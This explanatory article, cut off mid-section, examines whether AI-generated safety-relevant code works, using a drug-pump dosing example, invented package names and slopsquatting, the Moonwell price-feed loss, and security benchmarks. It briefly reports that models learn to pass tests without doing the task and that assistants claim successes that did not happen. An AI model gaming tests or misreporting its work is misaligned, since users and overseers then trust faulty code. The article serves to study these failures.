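# Writing safety-relevant code with AI assistants, and why it must be tested against the real world

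## What does it mean for generated code to work?

An AI assistant for programming, or AI pair programmer, is a language model that writes or changes code at a person's request. Assistants now produce a large share of the new code at big software companies, and most of it in at least one leading AI laboratory. Some of that code does little harm when it fails. For example, it might put a button in the wrong place on a web page, which is easy to fix. Other code sets the speed of a drug pump, controls who can read medical records, or measures whether an AI system will do something dangerous. A fault in such code can injure people, cost them money, or make a dangerous AI system appear safe.

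Generated code usually compiles into a program that a machine can run, and it usually reads well, but neither fact shows that the program does what its users need. When people say that code "works", they can be making claims of very different strength, from "the compiler accepted it" to "patients get the right dose", and a listener can easily mistake one for another.

### From finishing lines to running programs

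For at least 30 years, code editors have offered to complete code as programmers type. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a report by eu-LISA, the EU agency that manages large IT systems for security and justice, traces the history from Microsoft's IntelliSense to a language model of 2020. IntelliSense relied on the grammar of the programming language, the tools of the late 2000s used statistics, and the 2020 model had learned from 1.2 billion lines of source code. GitHub (2021), which runs the largest site for storing and sharing code, brought the idea to a wide public with a preview of Copilot. As the programmer typed, Copilot suggested whole lines or entire functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), which the programmer could accept or ignore.

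Chat assistants came next. People described what they wanted and pasted the returned snippet into their own files. Since early 2025, agents have done a growing part of the work. These are assistants that also run commands, read the results and decide their next step. Kumari writes in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that the newer tools take an instruction, work across several files, run the tests and submit the code for review. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents now delegate hours of work to other agents, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

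Programmers using the early Copilot could read every line as it entered the program, but those using an agent may first see the code as a finished change to a dozen files, along with tests that the same agent wrote. eu-LISA expects over-reliance on such output to produce error-prone software, with potentially severe security gaps, unless people review the output stringently.

### How much of the code they write

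The best-known figures come from the companies themselves. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generated 75% of all new code at the company in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers approve that code before Google uses it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* gives the share in October 2024 as 25%.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. The rest includes files that other software generated automatically, so people typed only part of it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company put Claude's share at more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026,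 according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That figure is harder to interpret. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", does not disclose how much of the code went into production without human changes, and warns investors that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Google and Anthropic also both sell coding assistants.

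Measurements across software more broadly are lower. Fortune (2026) reported in January on a study in *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub. In *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, Rojas (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so the true share is probably higher.

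These figures count different units (lines, functions and pull requests), so they should not be combined into one trend. They consistently show that the share of generated code is large and has grown quickly. They don't measure quality, since a company could report 80% even if every one of those lines were wrong.

The volume of generated code also matters because somebody has to check it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they merged changes that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without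 AI, up from 1% at the end of 2025. AI models made those time estimates, and Epoch AI treats them as an upper bound on the time saved. Reading code is faster than writing it, but changes this large still take a lot of careful reading.

### Code whose failure does harm

Safety-relevant code is code whose failure can harm people, expose or destroy data or money, or hide a danger in an AI system. Faults in these three kinds of code show up in different ways.

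Faults in code that controls physical equipment, such as pumps, brakes, lifts and flight controls, can injure or kill people, and restoring a backup can't undo that harm. The code must also produce the right output at the right time, since a correct braking command that arrives half a second late can still end in a crash. Safety standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices specify the evidence a manufacturer must produce.

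Ordinary use is a poor test of code that guards data or money, such as code that checks passwords, encrypts files, moves payments or keeps backups. An online shop's program might fetch an invoice by its number without checking that it belongs to the customer asking for it. Customers who click on their own invoices get the right ones, so the flaw could go unnoticed for years, until somebody types in a different number and reads a stranger's address.

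Code that tests, monitors or contains AI systems includes the scripts that put a model through dangerous tasks and count what it does, the monitors that scan an agent's actions, and the sandboxes that keep an agent away from outside networks. Suppose a script makes 1,000 attempts to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and records "no harmful output" whenever an attempt crashes. If 400 attempts crash, the score counts all 400 in the model's favour, even though they produced no results. Nobody may notice that a safety score is too good until someone relies on it. AI assistants already help with this kind of work. Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, according to Business Standard's report on the filing.

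### From compiling to working

Code can work by five increasingly demanding standards: it compiles, it runs, it passes its tests, it meets its specification (a statement of what the program must do), or it does what is needed in the real world. The failure rate that researchers measure for generated code depends on which standard they choose.

An invented example shows the differences. A hospital needs software for a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The doctor orders 5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The patient weighs 80 kg, and the solution contains 1,600 micrograms of the drug per millilitre. The pump takes its setting in millilitres per hour. The patient therefore needs 5 × 80 = 400 micrograms a minute, or 24,000 micrograms an hour, and the right setting is

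5 × 80 × 60 / 1,600 = 15 mL per hour.

An assistant writes the following function in the programming language C and leaves out the 60:

```c
double rate_ml_per_hour(double dose, double weight, double concentration)
{
    return dose * weight / concentration;
}
```

For this patient the function returns 0.25. At that setting the pump takes an hour to deliver the 400 micrograms that the patient needs every minute.

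The function compiles because it follows the rules of the language. A compiler rejects a missing bracket, a misspelled name or, in many languages, text where a number belongs. Here all three inputs are plain numbers (`double` is C's name for a number with decimals), and their types don't record that the dose is per minute and the result per hour. Some languages and libraries let programmers attach units to numbers, so that the compiler would reject this formula or the library would convert the minutes to hours, but someone has to choose to use them.

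The function also runs without crashing, but this shows only that it can produce an output for the inputs somebody tried. Other inputs may take other paths through the code, and a concentration of zero would make this function divide by zero. Two kinds of tool can help find such faults. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover paths that no trial has taken. It finds, for instance, a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. A sanitizer checks a program as it runs and reports memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, and undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose result the language doesn't define, so that the program may work correctly on one machine and not on another. Both tools take little effort to use and are worth having, but they mostly look for things that would be faults in any program. They would normally not report the missing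 60, because multiplying two numbers and dividing by a third is a valid calculation.

Tests can come closer, because a test compares what the program does with an expected answer. A unit test checks one small part, such as this function, on its own. An integration test checks that parts work together: that the dosing function, the screen and the pump's motor controller all use the same units, say. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* describes how software teams set such tests to run automatically whenever someone submits a change, to catch new code that breaks old functions or fails to work with the services around it. Whatever gives the tester the right answer for an input is the test oracle, and a test can be no better than its oracle. The assistant that wrote the pump function might add this unit test:

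```c
assert(rate_ml_per_hour(5, 80, 1600) == 5.0 * 80 / 1600);
```

The line stops the program if the two sides differ. Both are 0.25, so the test passes. But the oracle is the same wrong formula written out a second time, so adding a thousand more patients to the test would not reveal the error.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists supply a dosing table that they worked out by hand and checked before the software existed. The entry for 80 kg at 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, with this solution, is 15 mL per hour. The function returns 0.25, so the test fails on the first row. The table is no more sophisticated than the formula, but it catches the error because the pharmacists did not get their numbers from the code or from the assistant's idea of what the code should do. If the same assistant produced the table, it might also leave out the 60, so agreement between the table and the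 code would be much weaker evidence that the code is correct.

Code can pass a test against a good table and still not meet its specification. Checking whether code meets its specification is called verification, and testing usually verifies only a sample of the possible inputs. If the pump accepts 2,500 different weights, 500 doses and 20 concentrations, there are 25 million combinations, and a table of fifty rows covers fifty of them. This hardly matters for a one-line formula, because a formula that is right on fifty well-spread rows is very likely right everywhere. It matters more for code full of special cases, such as a different limit for newborns or a rounding rule for very low rates, because each branch can have its own fault. The specification also has to be precise enough to check against. For example, "calculate the pump rate" is too vague because it doesn't give the units, unlike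 "return the rate in millilitres per hour, for a dose in micrograms per kilogram per minute".

Suppose someone restores the 60, and the function then meets its specification by returning the right rate for all 25 million combinations. If a nurse on a ward that weighs patients in pounds enters 176 for the same 80 kg patient, the function correctly calculates 5 × 176 × 60 / 1,600 = 33 mL per hour, which is more than twice the right dose. If the pharmacy switches to a double-strength solution and nobody changes the setting, 15 mL per hour delivers 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of the 5 the doctor ordered. No test against the specification finds either problem, because the code does what the specification requires. Validation is checking that the specified behaviour is what people need in practice. It takes evidence from outside the specification, such as nurses using the pump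 on a ward, a scale, and a measuring cylinder under the outlet. The results often lead people to change the specification, in this case by making the screen show the unit next to the weight, or having the pump read the concentration from a barcode on the bag.

People who claim publicly that generated code works seldom specify which level they mean. Anthropic states that "Claude writes code that works", and bases this on how seldom its staff now correct or take over from Claude, and on the success rate of their sessions with its coding agent. On the most open-ended tasks, that rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges the sessions, and counts one as a success if the agent clearly accomplished the user's tasks without needing corrections. This is decent evidence that the assistant is useful, since programmers tend to complain when they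 get visibly broken code. But a programmer who asked for the pump function would have seen it compile and pass its test, and would have had no reason to correct it. The judge would probably have counted that session as a success unless it worked out the units itself.

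## Why does wrong generated code look right?

The pump function with the missing 60 was short, tidy and sensibly named. Generated code tends to look like this whether it is right or wrong, because a model learns what good code looks like from millions of examples, while the facts that make a particular program correct may appear in none of them.

In the first of two main training stages, a coding model learns from a huge collection of text and code to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so it produces what a programmer would most likely have written. Nearly every published file has matching brackets, descriptive names and comments in the usual places, and the model learns these patterns thoroughly. But whether a drug is ordered per minute or per hour depends on the hospital. A dosing formula that includes the factor of 60 to convert between the two and one that omits it are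 both ordinary lines of C, so a model that predicts likely code can produce either.

In the second stage, the model attempts programming tasks, software tests each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce output like the attempts that passed. This pushes the model towards code that works, but only in the cases the tests cover. If no test tries a concentration of zero, the model gets the same reward whether or not its code can handle one. Models can also learn to pass tests without doing the task, and assistants sometimes claim successes that didn't happen.

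### Facts that are not in the code

An assistant works from the request, the files it can open and, if it is an agent, the output of the commands it runs. Whether a program is correct often depends on facts that are in none of these. Suppose a clinic's database gives 1 January 1900 as the birth date of every patient whose age is unknown. The clerks know about this convention, but nobody wrote it down. Code that calculates ages from this column will be right for most patients but will treat the rest as more than 120 years old.

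Hardware can also behave unexpectedly. A temperature sensor may return its highest possible reading when its cable comes loose, and a program that uses every reading without checking it will then run the cooling at full power in a cold room. The amount of data matters too. A program that fetches orders from a database one at a time is fast with the 50 orders in a test file but may need hours for 5 million.

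When a fact is missing, the model usually uses the most common convention. If most columns called `price` hold dollars, its code will treat this one as dollars, even if this company stores cents. The guess is right most of the time, so people stop checking it. A new human colleague wouldn't know about the cents either, but would probably hear about them in the first few weeks, whereas an assistant may start every session without that information unless somebody puts it in a file. Access to the real database helps, but only if the agent looks at the data. A cup of coffee priced at 350, for example, would suggest that the column holds cents.

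### Invented packages and functions

Models also invent names of packages that the code depends on. Packages are bundles of code that other people have published, and most programs use them. Python programmers get them from a public registry called PyPI and JavaScript programmers from one called npm, and a single command installs a package by name. When a model names a package that doesn't exist, researchers call it a package hallucination. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts names that belong to a different programming ecosystem.

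The most recent rates of invented package names come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages the models mentioned did not exist at the time. Many answers mentioned no packages, so only 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

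Churilov took the questions from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, so the results are comparable. Spracklen's team tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. The commercial ones averaged 5.2% and the open ones 21.7%. The open model in the newer group, DeepSeek V3.2, has a rate of 4.8%, so that gap has closed. The best models' rate has hardly changed, from 3.59% in 2024 to 3.63% in 2026.

These rates are for models that answered each question once, without looking anything up. Churilov did not test agents, which get an error message if they try to install a nonexistent package and can then correct themselves. GPT-5.4-mini, which Churilov ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, so its remaining answers may not be a fair sample.

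The invented package names sound right for the same reason that the code looks right. Tutorials and forum posts often confuse the name used to import a library with the name used to install it. For example, a program loads Python's best-known image library with `import PIL`, but the package to install is called Pillow. Churilov suggests that models from different companies pick up the same mix-ups from the same public text. All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of those are one character away from the name of a real package. Models also stretch naming patterns too far. The web framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, which look like npm packages, but Ember ships them only inside its main package.

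An invented package usually does little harm, because the installation fails. It becomes dangerous if an attacker registers the name first and publishes malicious code under it. The installation then runs the attacker's code, and its success seems to the programmer to confirm that the package is real. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

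So far, attackers seem to have made little use of invented names. Churilov followed 2,282 of them for about six months. In that time, somebody registered 25, or 1.1%. At least one carried malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and defenders sometimes register such names to keep attackers away. More worryingly, the models suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. Registration is free, and Churilov estimates that a search for invented names on this scale costs an attacker about $1,160.

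The obvious defence is to look up every package name before installing it. The lookup has to use the live registry. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared names with lists from 2025, so they counted packages published since then as invented. Checking the live registry and correcting for mix-ups like the Pillow one lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

A lookup that only checks whether a package exists also can't tell a genuine package from a registered lookalike. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) presents a detector for code from models that run on a programmer's own machine. Half of the packages it flagged did exist, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. It caught these with a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry record. Bad names turned up in 0% to 10% of cases on routine requests and in 40% to 73% on prompts designed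 to provoke them, so the higher range doesn't describe ordinary work. *PackMonitor* proposes to block invented names while the model is still generating its answer, but any such check will miss lookalikes too if it tests only for existence.

Models invent functions too, and in Python these can stay hidden for a long time. This fragment is supposed to raise an alarm when a nightly backup fails:

```python
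try:
    copy_to_backup(records)
except OSError as error:
    logging.alert("Backup failed", error)
```

Python's `logging` package has no function called `alert`. A C compiler would normally reject a call to a function that doesn't exist. Python looks for the function only when it reaches that line, which here happens the first night a backup fails. Until then the program works, and on that night it crashes instead of recording the alarm. Static analysis finds this kind of error easily. It has more trouble with a real function that does something slightly different from what the model's code requires. For example, `time.sleep(500)` in Python waits 500 seconds, while JavaScript's `setTimeout` with the same number waits half a second.

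### Style as a misleading cue

People who write code carelessly tend to leave signs of it, such as uneven indentation, a variable called `temp2` or a comment that describes an older version of the code. Experienced reviewers slow down when they see these signs, because someone who was too rushed to name a variable well may also have been too rushed to check the units. An assistant writes in the same neat style whether it has good grounds for a line or is guessing, so a reviewer learns much less from the style.

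Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin put it more bluntly, as quoted in Rekt's *Moonwell*, "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good." This is one expert's impression, and measuring the effect would require giving reviewers the same fault in tidy and untidy code. But programmers recognise the general pattern. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, as summarised by the blogger Dubach, 66% of developers named output that is "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration. The survey also found that 46% did not trust what the tools produce, but a reviewer can distrust code in general without knowing which line is wrong.

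### The Moonwell failure

Collins was talking about Moonwell, a service that lends cryptocurrency. Its users deposit one currency as security and borrow another. If the security loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take the security in exchange. This is called liquidation, and bots compete to do it within seconds. The service therefore depends on its price feed, the software that supplies the value of each currency. The industry calls a price feed an oracle, which is unrelated to a test oracle.

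One of the currencies is cbETH, a token that stands for ether (ETH) on deposit plus the interest it has earned. In February 2026 one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH. To get the price in dollars, the software has to multiply this rate by the price of ether:

cbETH/ETH rate × ETH/USD price = 1.12 × $1,964 ≈ $2,200.

(The ether price here is inferred from the other two figures.) On 15 February, Moonwell switched to a new price feed that left out the second factor and priced cbETH at $1.12. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes Moonwell's incident report, which says the feed "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". Like the pump error, this was a missing factor that no compiler would detect.

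Pull request 578, a routine change to the price feeds of Moonwell's main markets, introduced the setting. According to Rekt, GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers approved the change, and Moonwell's members then passed it with 99.1% in favour.

It took effect at 18:01 UTC. Bots began liquidating loans in the same block, or batch of blockchain transactions. Four minutes later Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, noticed the wrong price and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing, but this could not stop the bots from liquidating existing loans. Correcting the feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and Moonwell's rules allowed no exception.

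Suppose a borrower has deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. At the feed's wrong price, her deposit is valued at $11.20. A bot repays roughly $11 of her loan and receives all 10 cbETH. She has lost $22,000 of collateral, and Moonwell has an unsecured loan of about $9,989 that she has no reason to repay.

Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH in total. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt in 11 currencies, some of it from a smaller group of users who deposited very little, borrowed cbETH at the false price and kept it. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026), an article written with the help of AI, reports that about 181 borrowers lost $2.68 million net. Under the plan, they would receive about $310,000 at once and the rest from future fees over up to a year. At $2,200 each, 1,096 cbETH are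 worth only $2.41 million, so the plan presumably includes liquidations that the first count left out.

#### Whose mistake was it?

The story spread because the change carried the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6". ForkLog's *Vibe Coding via Claude Opus Leads to Moonwell DeFi Project Breach* (2026) reports that the security auditor Pashov blamed the failure on code written with Claude. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, also attributes the faulty code partly to Claude.

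The evidence that the AI made the error is weaker than the headlines suggest. Rekt also concludes that it did, but the four small improvements it lists as Claude's contributions don't include the choice of the cbETH feed. A person may have chosen that feed, or Claude may have suggested it earlier. Pashov later softened his criticism, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. He granted that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and faulted the project for not testing rigorously enough.

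One of Claude's four contributions was a test that the price is greater than zero. This is a reasonable precaution, but $1.12 passes it despite being wrong by a factor of almost 2,000. Whoever wrote the faulty setting, Claude worked on the same change and did not notice the error.

#### The check that would have caught it

Anybody who knew roughly what cbETH cost could have seen the error at a glance. A program can make the same comparison, shown here with made-up function names:

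```python
reported = price_feed("cbETH")       # 1.12
market = exchange_price("cbETH")     # 2200.00
assert abs(reported - market) < 0.05 * market
```

The last line allows a difference of 5%, which is $110 here. The actual difference is $2,198.88, so the test fails. Moonwell had tests, but as the developer Mikko Ohtamaa pointed out, "there was no test case for price sanity".

Like the pharmacists' dosing table, the market price has to come from a source outside the change, such as an exchange. Moonwell could have run the comparison on a copy of the live system before the vote, when a correction would have taken a few minutes.

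A similar check could also run permanently and suspend liquidations whenever the feed and the market disagree. Its threshold is harder to choose, because two working price sources can drift more than 5% apart during a crash, and suspending liquidations then can also lose the lender money. But even a loose rule that the two prices must agree within a factor of two would have caught Moonwell's error. It would probably also have caught an earlier one in November 2025, when another Moonwell feed valued a single token at 1,649,934 ETH and the service ended up with $3.7 million of bad debt.

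### How well people and machines find faults

Moonwell's reviewers had no sign that anything was wrong. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied people who did. They gave 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland up to five small tasks, such as counting the negative numbers in a list. The students described each task to an assistant, which wrote the code. If the code was right, the system secretly added a small fault before showing it, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one or a loop that ran one step too far. If the code was already wrong, the system left it unchanged.

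When the first code the students saw had a planted fault and they chose to edit it themselves, they got it working without going back to the assistant 92% of the time, compared with 63% for the assistant's own errors. Half of the repairs to planted faults changed four characters or fewer, while the median repair to the assistant's own errors changed 24. The researchers caution that these figures don't show which kind of fault is harder, because they planted faults only in code that had been correct, while the assistant's own errors often arose because the student had described the task badly.

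The help the students had matters more than the percentages for judging whether readers notice faults. The course staff had told them that the assistant would probably make mistakes, and the system showed them a test that the code had failed, so they knew a fault existed and had an input that triggered it. The study therefore measures how well beginners repair code they know is faulty, and they would probably have succeeded less often without that knowledge. Professionals are more skilled, but they often start reviewing generated code without a warning or a failed test, and they have a great deal of it to read.

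AI reviewers don't reliably catch these mistakes either. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) had 26 AI agents search for known flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In one lending project with four serious flaws, only four of the 26 agents found any. Claude Opus 4.6, the model from the Moonwell change, found two. Every agent missed a place where the code rounded a result in the wrong direction. Rounding up and rounding down are both valid operations, so a reviewer has to work out who should lose the fraction of a cent. In a second project, no agent found either of the two flaws, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked one of the affected parts as secure. These agents used models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

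### Misjudging the help

Programmers can also be wrong about how much an assistant is helping them. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Yet the developers thought that AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

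The trial measured time rather than faults, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewing. But developers get much the same impression whether they are estimating time or reviewing code, because the assistant produces code quickly and it looks finished. If that impression misled experienced developers about how long their own work took, it is unlikely to be a good guide to whether a formula is missing a factor of 60.

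The measured slowdown is probably out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR regards the data as very weak evidence for the size of any gain. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the data probably miss the largest savings. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in 2026 than in early 2025, but Bowley is right to object to posts that present the 18% as an established gain.

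The developers could still tell, to some extent, which tasks AI would speed up. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial saving.

People still report much larger gains from AI than any of the trials have measured. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. The two results are not directly comparable, because they come from different people and the survey estimate was of value,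 while the trial measured speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, and METR suspects that they had the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains in mind.

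## How often does code that compiles, or passes its tests, turn out to be wrong?

Short programs written by today's models rarely fail to compile. When researchers examine the code more closely, they find faults in anywhere from about 2% to about 75% of it. The range is wide mainly because they define faults differently and study different programs.

### Compiling and being secure

Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, asks each model to complete a function that has a comment describing what it should do. Each task has a secure and an insecure solution, and Veracode checks the result for known flaws with its own static analysis tool (*Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, 2026). The newest round covers 11 new models and 80 tasks (*2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, 2026). The tests span four programming languages and four categories of flaw, according to a post of the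 same name on the company's forum (SamHouston, 2026).

Nearly 100% of the AI-generated code that Veracode tested had valid syntax, but only about 56% of tasks produced code in which its tool found no security flaw (Underhill, *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, 2026). That average covers more than 100 models over four rounds of testing (Veracode, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer*, 2026). It has barely risen from its initial 55% (The Next Web, *AI writes half our code now*, 2026).

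The average hides large differences between kinds of flaw. Models did well on SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the text becomes part of the command. They passed about 83% of those tasks, and 87% of the tasks on choosing a sound encryption algorithm. They passed only about 15% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a visitor's text in a way that makes other people's browsers run it as code, and 12% of those on log injection. This line of Python has a log injection flaw:

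```python
log.info("Failed login: " + username)
```

A visitor can type a username that contains a line break followed by a made-up entry, and the log will then record something that never happened.

A test with only the two easy categories would have produced a headline figure of about 85%, and one with only the two hard categories about 14%. The difference probably comes from where the model has to find the facts it needs. The safe way to query a database is a fixed pattern that has appeared in tutorials for years, and a model can copy it. Whether text needs cleaning before it goes into a log depends on where the text came from, which may only be shown in another file.

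GPT-5.5 passed 68% of the tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 62%, while six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for those that don't. Size made little difference, and models built for coding did no better than general ones.

Veracode has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the kind of tool they support using. It also grades the code with its own product, which may flag code that no attacker could exploit and miss flaws it has no rule for. The company didn't test human programmers, so the 44% failure rate doesn't show whether the models are worse than people. Every task was also designed to have both a secure and an insecure solution, which many functions don't have, so the rate doesn't apply to code in general.

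A second study checked whether the code worked, not just whether its syntax was valid. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, describes how Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 tasks. Some tasks asked for short snippets. Others placed the model inside an open-source project at a point where the real software once had a vulnerability. The models solved between 83% and 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose.

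Checkmarx, another seller of security tools, initiated and paid for this study, though it says The Weather Report kept full control of the benchmarks. Checkmarx reports the 24% to 36% that was secure as a share of the working code, while Lagonsin reports it as a share of all answers. The difference is small. If 90 of 100 answers work, 24 to 36 are secure on Lagonsin's reading and 22 to 32 on Checkmarx's.

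GPT-5.5 passed 68% of Veracode's tasks, but no model scored above 36% here. At least part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. Each is set where a real project once had a vulnerability, so at least one programmer had already made the same mistake. The tasks are a good test of whether a model can avoid a known mistake, but a poor basis for estimating how often it makes such mistakes in everyday work.

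Kabanov also tried to improve the results, but telling the models to follow good security practice raised the share of secure, working answers by only 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks set in real projects. Asking them to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions. It helped more to have the model first write a threat model, a list of ways somebody might attack the code, which raised the share to between 43% and 49%. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, with four to five times as much computation. In several cases the planning notes included the right defence but the code was still vulnerable, so a team that read only the plan would wrongly think the defence was in place.

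### Reading the code and running it

Veracode's tool reads code without running it. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, looked at how much the verdict depends on that choice. They collected 8,918 programs in C++, a language in which a faulty program can read or overwrite memory that it should not touch. Three AI models wrote 7,223 of them and people wrote the other 1,695, all for the same 851 problems from programming contests. The team then checked every program with several tools. In this table the AI column pools the three models:

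| Check | AI programs | Human programs |
|---|---|---|
| Program compiles | 91% | 98% |
| Static analysis with cppcheck gives a warning | 38% | 45% |
| Static analysis with clang-tidy gives a warning | 30% | 59% |
| Sanitizer reports a violation (of programs that compile) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Bounded model checker reports a violation (of programs it could decide) | 57% | 60% |

The sanitizers found 3.6 times as many faulty programs among the AI code as among the human code. They report a violation only when it happens during a run, so they give almost no false alarms. Under static analysis, the AI programs looked as safe as the human ones, or safer, but most of cppcheck's warnings concerned style, such as an unused variable, and longer programs got more of them.

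After Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for problem difficulty and overall test failures, the AI programs still had 2.15 times the odds of a violation (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03). At rates this low, twice the odds is nearly twice the probability. The result held when each model wrote its programs again. Adding two clean human examples to the prompt made no measurable difference, but that trial was too small to rule out a modest effect.

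The bounded model checker, which searches for inputs that break a program but follows each loop only a limited number of times, gave the opposite result. Among the programs it could decide, the AI programs had 0.75 times the odds of a violation after adjustment. However, it could decide only 40% of the programs, and it considers every input a program could receive, including ones the contest rules exclude. In one problem, it reported a violation because the program would fail if a list had about minus two billion entries.

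The tools also flagged different programs. Among those with at least one test to run, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker 1,280, but only 120 programs were on both lists. The sanitizers caught one program that counted its steps in a variable with a maximum of about 2.1 billion. Some large inputs needed more steps than that, and the counter overflowed in three of the eight tests. The model checker followed the loop for only ten iterations, found no error and passed the program.

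#### What happens among programs that pass

Most teams would never release a program that fails its tests, so it is more useful to compare only programs that pass all of them. Among these, the order reverses: the sanitizers found violations in 14 of 764 AI programs (1.8%) and 27 of 748 human ones (3.6%).

This doesn't make the AI code safer. Only 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human ones, so the AI programs that passed are a small group and probably come from the easier problems. The counts of 14 and 27 are also small. But the result does limit what we can conclude from the doubled odds, which are an average over all the programs, including many that nobody would use. For a team that already discards code that fails its tests, the study provides no evidence that AI code has more memory faults than human code, but it provides good evidence that passing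 tests doesn't rule out such faults in either.

The human programs had another advantage, because the contest site had accepted all of them, possibly after several failed attempts, while the AI programs were first attempts. Yet a quarter of the accepted programs failed at least one test in the study, which suggests that its set-up marked some correct programs as wrong. This can easily happen with contest problems, because many have more than one right answer.

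The models were also well behind the most capable ones available. Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about larger commercial ones. Their figures for the tools probably apply more widely than those for the models, because a stronger model may well produce fewer overflows, but a static analyser will still miss most of the faults that appear only when the code runs.

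#### The same fault in different languages

Running a program reveals a fault only if something reports it, and programming languages differ a lot in which faults they report. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 programs that failed to compile or stopped with an error while running. Seven models had written the programs in C, C++, Java and Rust to solve 1,651 contest-style problems.

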